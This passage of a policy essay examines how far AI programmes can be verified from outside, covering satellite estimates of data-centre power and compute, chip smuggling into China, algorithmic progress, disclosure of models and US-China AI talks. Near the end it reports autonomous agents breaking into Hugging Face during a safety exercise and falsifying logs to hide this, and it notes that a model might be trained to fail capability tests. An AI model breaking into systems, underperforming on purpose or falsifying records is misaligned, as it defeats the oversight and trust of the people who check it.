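Kataev's papers also undermine Tsypkin's contrast between candid civilians and deceitful soldiers. When Shevardnadze admitted the radar violation in October 1989, he said it had taken the leadership some time to learn the whole truth. Tsypkin believed him and blamed the military for misleading him. But Shevardnadze had signed the November 1987 paper on what Moscow might get in return for action on the radar, so Hoffman considers his claim dubious. Nine months after that admission, Shevardnadze gave Baker the denial about biological weapons. He later alluded to the episode in his memoirs as an unpleasant story he did not intend to tell.

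## How much of an AI programme can be seen from outside

American satellites were best at revealing Soviet weapons that were large and fixed in place. AI data centres are also large and fixed. Each houses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which supply the processing power, or compute, to train AI models and run them for customers. Premise 1 carries over to AI if outsiders can already see most of what a government or company would want to hide about its compute.

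### What gives a data centre away

Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks large data centres using commercial satellite images, building permits and company statements. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory: rows of cooling units with fans, on the roof or around the building, to remove the large amount of heat the chips produce; a line of backup diesel generators along one side; and a nearby substation that connects the site to the grid.

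A search usually begins with a rough location. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers looked through satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found large new buildings there and recognised the design from an Amazon site in Indiana.

Public records reveal much of what satellite images don't show. An American data centre normally needs an air pollution permit for its diesel generators, which gives their number and size. The application may also include blueprints and the owner's name. Grid operators announce large new customers, and companies often publicise their own sites. Most of the data centres that Epoch tracks are in the United States, where such records are easier to find. China can learn from these records, much as the Soviet Union did from American trade journals.

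Chinese sites are still visible from orbit. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia from the start of land clearing in October 2023. A working data centre has to get rid of its heat, and the researchers judged that a building was running when turning fans left coloured smears in the images or water vapour hung over the cooling towers. They also noticed cars parked in front of one building. By August 2026 they counted three buildings in operation. A missile silo, by contrast, looks the same from above whether it is full or empty.

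### From fans to megawatts

Epoch estimates the power available to a site's computing equipment from its cooling equipment. It multiplies the number of cooling units by the capacity of each, which it infers from the number and size of the fans, then subtracts a little for heat from other sources. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document.

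Epoch AI says that about 80 per cent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That is a good result for an estimate from photographs, but few independent checks support it. Epoch knew the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and it had adjusted the model to fit its reference data. Analysts can also misidentify equipment. Epoch initially mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and the model gave an impossible 1,500 MW for one building.

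Combining several sources gives a better estimate of a site's power. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch used six sources, including the substations, the gas turbines and direct reports. The resulting estimates of each building's total power ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch chose 147 MW.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, as the largest site that Epoch tracked in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW for computing. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, is second with 946 MW, and Abilene is third with 824 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The figures for the sites are capacities, and a site may draw less. They also go out of date quickly. Epoch listed Abilene at 421 MW until 28 October, when it revised the figure to 618 MW, and it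 added another 206 MW on 1 November.

Other analysts do not always agree with Epoch. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch ranked New Carlisle as the first site to reach 1,000 MW, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies rather than publishing it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, so outsiders cannot easily tell why the rankings differ.

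### From megawatts to training compute

Power is a poor guide to compute unless the observer knows which chips a site contains. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. The figures below come from its *AI data centers updates* for October and November 2026, except the last column, which is calculated from the other two.

| Site | Power for computing | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
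|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Lake Mariner (used by Anthropic) | 210 MW | 293,000 | 1,400 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| Huawei Wuhu | 197 MW | 53,000 | 270 |

New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less compute. Horinger has 18 per cent of the power of Colossus 2 but only 7 per cent of its compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, mainly because Huawei's chips deliver less compute for the same electricity.

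The increase of 206 MW at Abilene on 1 November illustrates how uncertainty grows between the photograph and the model. Epoch recorded 100,800 more Nvidia B300 chips, which works out at 2.04 kilowatts per chip. OKDIARIO's *Nvidia sells one chip for every four Huawei ships* reports a similar specification from Nvidia itself, up to 142 kilowatts for a rack of 72 such chips, or 1.97 kilowatts per chip.

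Suppose an observer estimated 206 MW using only photographs of the new cooling equipment. Allowing for Epoch's usual error, the true figure would probably lie between 147 and 288 MW. If the observer knew that the chips were B300s, that range would imply between 72,000 and 141,000 of them. If the chips could be any of those in the table above, the compute could be between 40,000 and 402,000 H100-equivalents.

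The next step is to estimate how much training the site could do. An H100 can perform at most 1.979 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, but no training run reaches this. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, assumes that chips do useful calculations at 30 per cent of their peak speed while a run is making progress, and that, because of failures and delays, runs make progress for only 40 to 75 per cent of the elapsed time. The 30 per cent figure comes from a run on Huawei chips, and Nvidia chips may do better. On these assumptions, 255,000 H100-equivalents working for 90 days would perform about 6.8 × 10²⁶ operations.

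| Quantity | Low | Best guess | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power for computing | 147 MW | 206 MW | 288 MW | 2 |
| B300 chips, if the type is known | 72,000 | 100,800 | 141,000 | 2 |
| H100-equivalents, if the type is unknown | 40,000 | 255,000 | 402,000 | 10 |
| Operations in 90 days of training | 7.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 19 |

The last row assumes that the whole site trains one model. If the share of the site used for that model could be anywhere from a quarter to all of it, the low figure falls to 1.8 × 10²⁵ and the high figure is 76 times the low one. These are outer limits, since the true value is unlikely to be at the extreme on every step, and a real observer would usually know who owned the site and roughly which chips were on sale when it opened.

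Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3, an advanced Chinese model of 2026, took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, though he had to guess how much data its developer used. Almost all of the range in the example is above that figure. The observer could therefore say with some confidence that the site could have trained such a model in three months, but not that it did. Photographs of China's missile silos have the same limitation.

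### What the power figure leaves open

An estimate of a data centre's computing capacity can depend more on which chips are inside than on how accurately the photographs are read. On 6 November Epoch cut its figure for Huawei's data centre at Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, although its estimate of the site's electrical power hardly changed. It had assumed that the site used about 100,000 Huawei chips of one type, but now believes that it has about 89,000 Huawei chips of three types and about 84,000 Nvidia H20s. If the new figure is right, the earlier one was more than 80 per cent too high.

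The owner of a data centre is often not its user. Epoch AI lists Colossus 1 as owned by SpaceXAI and used by its competitor Anthropic. Many rental agreements are secret, and Epoch marks some of its owner and user entries as speculative. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute unless it requires sellers to identify their customers.

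It is also hard to tell from outside whether a site is training a model or serving customers, since both produce heat. The two kinds of work are becoming more alike. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model practises on problems and learns from the results. According to Cunningham, most of the time in this stage now goes on generating possible answers, which is also what a model does for customers. Electricity use alone would be weak evidence of which kind of work the chips were doing.

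Smaller sites are easy to miss. Epoch generally includes a data centre only if it will eventually have about 100 MW for computing, though it sets a lower threshold outside the United States. It estimates that its database covers 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The rest is not necessarily secret, because Epoch starts with the biggest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. But some buildings show little of their capacity from outside, such as Amazon's standard data centre, which can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious external fans.

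### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

The Chinese company DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for training a strong model with few chips. According to its technical report, it trained the V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days of continuous use. The reported cost of roughly $5.6 million excluded earlier research and experiments, as OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* points out. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation.

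The two figures are compatible because DeepSeek counted the chips used for one training run, while SemiAnalysis estimated all the chips the company could use, including for research and for serving customers. Readers who mistook the first figure for the second would have greatly underestimated DeepSeek's resources.

A leaked transcript later provided a figure in between. According to the transcript, the founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that the company had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-generation chips. He also said that Huawei had allocated it 16,000 chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer ones. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript is genuine. Liang would also have had reasons to adjust the figure, since he was asking investors for money and describing a shortage of compute as the main gap with American companies.

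The type of chip is in dispute as well. In 2025 the news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was using 2,000 to 2,300 smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek denied this and said it was training its next model on H800s and Huawei chips, and that Nvidia called smuggling of the kind described "far-fetched". When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it emphasised how well the model worked on Huawei's chips. Jing Yang of The Information has since said that V4 was trained on Blackwells. Cunningham finds that Huawei's chips could plausibly serve the company's customers and handle much of its later-stage training, but that nothing published establishes where the main training run took place.

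Better photographs would not have settled any of this, because either group of chips could occupy part of an ordinary commercial data centre. An H100 server draws about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, according to figures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). If an H800 needs about the same, the chips that trained V3 drew less than 3 MW. Cunningham estimates the power of the 16,000 Huawei chips at about 23 MW. Almost everything outsiders have learned about DeepSeek's chips came from its staff and suppliers, intentionally or not.

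### Smuggled chips in China

Estimates of China's total compute depend heavily on how many Nvidia chips smugglers have brought in. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country. The 90 per cent confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch reached this figure in two ways. First it added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters more, and Epoch could say only that investigators had probably detected between 10 and 80 per cent of the total. The other method multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sold. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and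 700,000.

The agreement with earlier estimates offers limited reassurance because the estimates are not independent. CNAS (2025), a study by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. It estimated that 140,000 chips had entered China in 2024, with a possible range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch's count of dealers also drew on it, so an error in CNAS's assumptions could affect all three.

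A government planning for the worst case would assume that China has 1.6 million smuggled chips, nearly two and a half times Epoch's median estimate. Those chips would make up most of China's compute. China could correct an overestimate by declaring its chips, but doing so would reveal how many it had acquired in breach of American rules and help investigators trace the sellers.

Satellites help little here because the chips are probably spread across many sites. Together, 660,000 H100-equivalents would draw roughly 530 to 860 MW, depending on the chip generation, a load comparable to that of the Abilene data centre. But Chinese dealers have described orders of a few hundred or a few thousand chips at a time, and 2,000 H100s need less than 3 MW.

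Journalists made the best-documented discoveries from written records. *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, by Zhao, Wee and colleagues, describes a New York Times investigation of loan records at China's central bank. Companies had pledged computer servers as collateral and listed their serial numbers, without naming Nvidia. The reporters checked the numbers on the manufacturers' websites and identified nearly 400 servers with advanced Nvidia chips, including 28 with Blackwell chips.

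Existing estimates may be too low. The Information found that one network of companies had imported about 240,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Alice Huang Network's Nvidia Chip Imports May Be Just The Tip*. All the cases Epoch listed in April totalled about 157,000 chips, though the two counts may overlap and The Information's covers a longer period.

### Searching for undeclared sites

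Researchers who design AI treaties assume that satellites will be only one of several ways to check them. An early study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), compared the problem with nuclear inspection. Baker thought that states might object to disclosing where their data centres were, but that they had accepted similar or more intrusive demands in the past. Nearly all states have declared their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. His optimism depended on inspectors having a way to check chips without exposing the owner's data and software. He also thought states would probably accept less inconvenience for AI than for nuclear weapons as long as they considered AI less urgent.

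The nuclear record also shows the danger of watching only declared sites. Early inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty concentrated on these and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting. States then gave inspectors stronger powers to investigate suspect sites, and Baker found no known major failure of the strengthened system.

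Proposals from 2025 apply this lesson by combining methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using suppliers' records, news and social media posts, and ordinary and infrared images to find suspicious places for inspectors to visit. Inspectors would also compare declared data centres with their building plans to check for hidden rooms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds spies, whistleblowers and the study of power grids, but cautions that some remote methods may not distinguish a data centre from other underground construction. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) assesses whether heat, sound or images would reveal a site on the seabed, a question it says nobody had seriously investigated.

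Combining methods works best if they fail for different reasons. Three methods that each missed half of all hidden sites would together miss one in eight if their failures were unrelated. But the same government may control the power company, the building permits and the local press, so methods that rely on these sources could all fail at once. Estimating detection rates for undeclared data centres reliably would require experience with an actual agreement. Investigators have pursued chip smuggling for years, yet Epoch's range for it is 10 to 80 per cent, which suggests that any figure for data centres would now be very uncertain.

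Hiding a given amount of compute is also getting easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, but the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. After three more years at that rate, the same compute would need only about 32 MW, and better training methods would reduce the requirement further. Meanwhile, the record for data centre power is doubling every ten months. A developer that wants the most compute in the world will therefore remain conspicuous for some time, but one content to match the leaders of a few years earlier may not.

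Even with full access to a data centre, inspectors would have a harder task than they had under the INF Treaty. INF inspectors could tell a banned SS-20 from a permitted SS-25 by measuring the neutrons from its warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, observe that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements like this, which experts on both sides can check against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable test for whether an AI system will cause harm.

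### Whether a declaration would be cheap

A state loses almost nothing and gains very little by declaring the location of a data centre that anyone can find on the internet, because its rivals already know about the site. Epoch publishes satellite views of the largest data centres, so an enemy who wanted to bomb the one in Abilene would not need an official statement to locate it.

Declaring a small site gives away more than declaring a large one, since a hidden location may be the small site's only protection. Declaring what a large site is used for also gives away more than declaring that it exists. Suppose a country has ten big data centres and trains its most advanced model in one of them. A rival that could not identify that centre would have to disrupt all ten to be sure of stopping the work. If the country honestly declared each site's use, the rival would have to disrupt only one.

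Some strategists expect governments to consider such attacks. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the major powers would deter each other through "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". As Fujimoto and Benz describe it, any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI would face preventive sabotage by its rivals. Secrecy could then be dangerous, because a rival that can see a huge new data centre but not what happens inside may assume the worst and attack a harmless project. A state with nothing alarming to hide could therefore become safer by letting inspectors in. But if a state was close to a decisive advantage, inspections would give its rivals a reason to attack and show them which site to target.

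Baker's comparison with nuclear bases may therefore understate the risk of revealing where data centres are. The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to reveal where it kept missiles it was about to destroy. Later treaties covered weapons that stayed in service, but both sides also had submarines at sea that could retaliate if an enemy attacked the bases. A data centre cannot be moved out of an enemy's reach. Epoch values the one at New Carlisle at $39 billion, and a replacement would take more than a year to build even at the current pace of construction.

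## Whether openness about AI models and methods would be cheap

A rival that knew exactly how many chips a country had would still not know how good its AI models were, because capability also depends on algorithms and training data. These determine how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and satellites can't photograph them. Keeping them secret may lead rivals to overestimate a country's capability, as premise 2 requires, but a country that tried to correct the overestimate might reveal its methods.

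### Why compute is a weak guide to capability

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that it very likely took less compute to train.

Developers train a model in two main stages. They pre-train it to predict text from an enormous collection, then post-train it to do better at particular kinds of task. Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques for training "reasoning" models then made post-training so effective that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch's illustration, a developer could now spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training to match a model that would previously have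 needed $200 million and $2 million.

An analyst who relied on OpenAI's past behaviour would have been badly wrong about how much pre-training compute GPT-5 used. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pre-training if the pattern had continued. The CIA made the same kind of mistake when it based its forecasts of Soviet missiles on the rapid deployments of the late 1960s.

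Compute is still some guide to what a developer can do over several years. Epoch thinks OpenAI's total use of compute for research probably rose between the two models, even though the final training run shrank. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* adds that most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and will probably find more good methods. But an outsider who sees the chips running cannot tell what the experiments have found.

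### What a one-year lead in methods is worth

Researchers measure progress in methods by how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that it fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, counting only pre-training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training. For each level of capability, it fitted a line to the models that had reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median line implied a 16-fold improvement a year, and a weighted average implied about 60-fold.

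| Estimate | Gain per year | Time for the compute needed to halve | Gain over three years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 7.6 months | 27× |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 3.6 months | 1,000× |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 3 months | 4,100× |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 2 months | 216,000× |

The best guess in the second row comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which gives an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. According to the paper, lines like MIRI's are often based on a handful of models and have occasionally produced absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. Other studies fit a statistical model to all the data at once. One assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false, and a critic calculated that the true rate might be as little as a ninth of the study's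 estimate.

Suppose two countries each train a model with 10²⁶ operations, and one is a year ahead in methods. The other would need 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match its model if methods improve threefold a year, or 6 × 10²⁷ if they improve 60-fold. Even a country that knew its rival's compute exactly would therefore face a twentyfold range for the rival's effective strength. If it did not know which of them was a year ahead, the rival's effective strength at the higher rate could be anywhere from a sixtieth of its own to sixty times its own.

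The 60-fold figure probably overstates a leader's advantage. It measures how quickly developers reduced the cost of reaching a level that somebody had already reached, and followers can learn from the leader's publications and products. Nobody has shown that a leader improves its own methods as fast, but an official planning for the worst case would have trouble ruling it out.

Uncertainty about methods multiplies uncertainty about hardware. An observer who saw only the new cooling equipment at Abilene could narrow the amount of training done there in three months to a 19-fold range. A 20-fold uncertainty about methods would widen that range to 380-fold. A complete and verified declaration of the chips would reduce it to 20-fold.

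The source of the gains affects who could use a method after learning it. Epoch's post attributes much of the improvement to better data, including data generated by other models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. Other methods give larger gains at larger scale. In experiments the post describes, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending that trend to 10²³ operations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, though that is far beyond the range tested. If the pattern holds, explaining such a method would help a country with a million advanced chips much more than a country with a thousand.

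### Why a model costs more to show than a missile

An American inspector at a Soviet base could count the SS-20s without learning enough to build one. But a rival who copies an AI model's weights has the model itself, and the owner may not notice because the original is still there.

A rival who learns a training method gains less than one who copies the weights. Epoch points out that scaling up post-training takes a great deal of experimentation and specially collected data, which a written description does not supply. But a rival can learn from the description which experiments are worth running, and even the news that something works can save effort. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its lead. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. This shows how briefly a lead can last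 even when the leader hides its method, though it does not prove that OpenAI's announcement helped DeepSeek, which may already have been working along the same lines.

Some recorded losses involve methods. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In 2022 and 2023 he had copied confidential documents about the hardware and software of Google's AI supercomputers.

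Other disputes concern distillation, which requires no break-in because the copier only has to use the model as a customer would. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Both accusers compete with the companies they named, and outsiders cannot check the account records. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that such accusations have nevertheless become an obstacle to diplomacy.

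None of these cases involved stolen weights. That is weak reassurance, since a successful thief would have no reason to announce the theft.

AI methods lose their value faster than military secrets usually did. The Soviet Union could hide a technical weakness for decades, but Epoch found that it typically takes less than a year for frontier capabilities to reach models that anyone can run on a personal computer. A developer might therefore lose little advantage by publishing a year-old method, but doing so would not reassure a rival much either. The rival would still have to guess at the past year of progress, which could be worth anything from 3× to 60×.

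Disclosure also harms some countries more than others, although the earlier disclosure model assumed the same harm for every state. In AI, the leader has the most valuable methods to lose, and a country that is behind has little the leader would want to copy. The countries most willing to be open may therefore be the ones their rivals worry about least.

### Whether secrecy inflates estimates of AI

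The best-known misjudgment of a rival's progress in AI was an underestimate, and secrecy did not cause it. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, because investors had not expected a Chinese company to do so well with so few chips. DeepSeek had published its V3 model a month earlier, along with the number of chips and hours the final training run took, but most people outside the field had not paid attention.

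Secrecy about unreleased models can also produce underestimates. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 that were produced by an unreleased model. Anyone who judged the company only by the models its customers could use would have missed this one. The manuscripts showed part of what the model could do, at a time OpenAI chose, but not how it worked or whether OpenAI had a better one.

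A government could overestimate a rival by just as much, because nothing visible sets an upper limit on the rival's capabilities. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. They might improve their own software, use the improvement to do better research, and become far more capable without any new hardware. Satellite photographs taken before and after would look the same. According to Epoch's post, the loop might stall because some methods help only with more compute. But a government that thinks such a loop is plausible cannot rule it out just because a rival has built no new data centres.

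American officials generally do not describe China as stronger than it looks. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who leads the American side in talks on AI, said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in developing its own chips and the systems around them, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the United States is ahead overall but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Neither remark is a worst-case estimate, but both men were speaking in public, and classified assessments may be more pessimistic.

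Bessent's remark also bears on premise 3, that a country suffers when others overestimate it. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that in the same week the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. So the administration tightened its controls despite its low opinion of Chinese chips. If it wants to preserve a lead rather than respond to a particular Chinese threat, proof that China was weaker than expected would not change the policy, and might even encourage the administration to think the controls were working.

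Developers who claim to have held back could gain from being believed. In late 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, wrote that their companies had slowed internal development, and Altman added that this had hurt OpenAI's competitive position. Chinese specialists at a forum in Hong Kong rejected calls to do the same, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said the pace of development should depend on evidence and market forces, not on powerful figures with vested interests.

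Gong objected to the executives' motives, and better evidence might not have persuaded him. But the companies could not have answered him with satellite photographs, since a data centre may look just as busy during a slowdown. Like the Soviet Union in the 1980s, the companies claimed to be less threatening than others feared, and they needed to give outsiders some kind of access to prove it.

### Disclosing results without the model

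A developer can publish how a model performs in tests without publishing its weights, much as a military can reveal that a stealth aircraft exists without revealing how it avoids radar. Leading developers already publish such results when they release new models, and government institutes in the United States and Britain have tested some models before release. In November 2024 the institutes published joint results for a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

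Test results are much better at proving what a model can do than what it cannot do. A model that breaks into a computer network during a test has shown that it can, but one that fails may have had poor instructions or too little time, or its developer may have trained it to fail. The result is a lower limit on the model's abilities, whereas someone planning for the worst case needs the upper limit. The developer could also have a stronger model that it did not submit. A low score would therefore do little to help a country show that it had nothing alarming.

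Embedded evaluators could deal with part of this problem. These outside experts work inside a company and examine its models and safety measures during development, so they are better placed to learn about models the public has never seen. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to admitting them, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These are voluntary promises by private companies, which can withdraw them. A more basic difference from Soviet practice is that the inspectors at Votkinsk worked for the American government, and the Soviet Union had no say in what they reported. An evaluator whom Anthropic admits may satisfy American customers and regulators, but Beijing would have to trust both the evaluator and the company.

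Outsiders have already examined unreleased AI systems after something went wrong. In July 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents, built with OpenAI's models, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of the agents' behaviour the following month. VOA notes that the agents tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Unlike a missile, an AI system with access to its own records might alter the evidence that inspectors rely on.

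The most ambitious methods would confirm a claim about a training run without exposing the model. Baker suggests building them into the chips, relying on a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in which each chip would occasionally record a short digital fingerprint of the weights it was using. Nobody could reconstruct the weights from the fingerprint, but any change to the weights would change it. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a sample of chips, then check that repeating parts of the declared run produced the same ones. If the developer had secretly trained something else on those chips, they would hold fingerprints that the declared run could not reproduce.

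The inspectors would learn how much compute the run had used and whether the declaration was honest without taking the model away, although somebody would have to repeat parts of the training on computers that both sides trusted. The factory sensor in the INF negotiations served a similar purpose, but it was a real device, while the system for chips is a proposal that Baker thinks needs substantial research before governments could rely on it.

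Even a perfect check on compute would only limit capability for a while. Suppose an agreement forbade training runs above a certain size. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold each year, then after three years a run just below the limit would produce a model that would have needed 1,000 times as much compute at the start. Baker recognises that the limit would have to fall over time. To decide how fast to lower it, governments would need to know how quickly methods were improving, which developers have good reason to hide.

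Baker observes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The superpowers allowed inspections of their intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones, which mattered more to them. A first agreement on AI could likewise cover only large data centres and a few tests. That would leave most of the uncertainty about methods, but it would give both sides some experience of inspection before deciding on anything more sensitive.

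It is less clear what the inspectors would eventually look for. Fujimoto and Benz discuss mechanistic interpretability, which involves working out from a model's internal structure what it is doing and why. They judge that its methods are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Developers face the same difficulty. Xue Lan, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, warned at the Hong Kong forum that companies may not know in advance when a model will exceed the limits they have set. An AI developer could therefore make an honest declaration about a model and still be wrong, whereas the Soviet government knew how many SS-20s it had.

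### Releasing the weights

Some developers disclose much more than any arms inspector would ask for by publishing their models' weights for anyone to download, as DeepSeek did with V3 and R1. A rival government doesn't have to estimate what these models can do, because it can run as many tests as it likes on its own computers without telling anyone which ones.

AI developers do not seem to have released models openly to reassure rivals, so these releases do not show that the Soviet argument applies to AI. Publishing a model attracts users and researchers, and a company behind the leaders gives up less by doing it. DeepSeek's release also did little to calm anyone, because it revealed a real strength, as Moscow's display of the Blackjack bomber did in 1988.

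The release also reveals less than it appears to, because the weights do not show what data the developer used, which earlier experiments failed, or what it is training now. The dispute over which chips DeepSeek had used, for example, continued long after millions of people had access to its models. A release is also permanent, because nobody can recall weights that others have copied, whereas a host that allows one inspection can refuse the next.

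### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to share

The United States and China discussed AI within their regular trade negotiations for the first time in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced that they would continue their talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), while *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, refers simply to a dialogue on AI.

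The announcement left out the details that would make the channel useful. As the Greek technology site InfoCom points out, it did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. By comparison, the Stockholm agreement set the number of troops and tanks that required notice, the number of days' warning and the number of inspections a year.

Bessent was a little more specific in a November speech, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That would mean sharing testing methods rather than results. Either country would lose very little by doing so, since many testing methods are already public, and it would reveal very little about either country's models. The main benefit may come later, because two governments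 that agree on how to test a model would have less to argue about if they ever decided to exchange scores.

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round would take place on 27 November. By early December, the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by Free Press Journal. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. Gong Ke urged the governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

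According to Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at the Shenzhen summit that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how it would monitor the other's compliance. An outsider could hardly monitor it, because a command centre looks the same whether an officer or a computer makes the decision.

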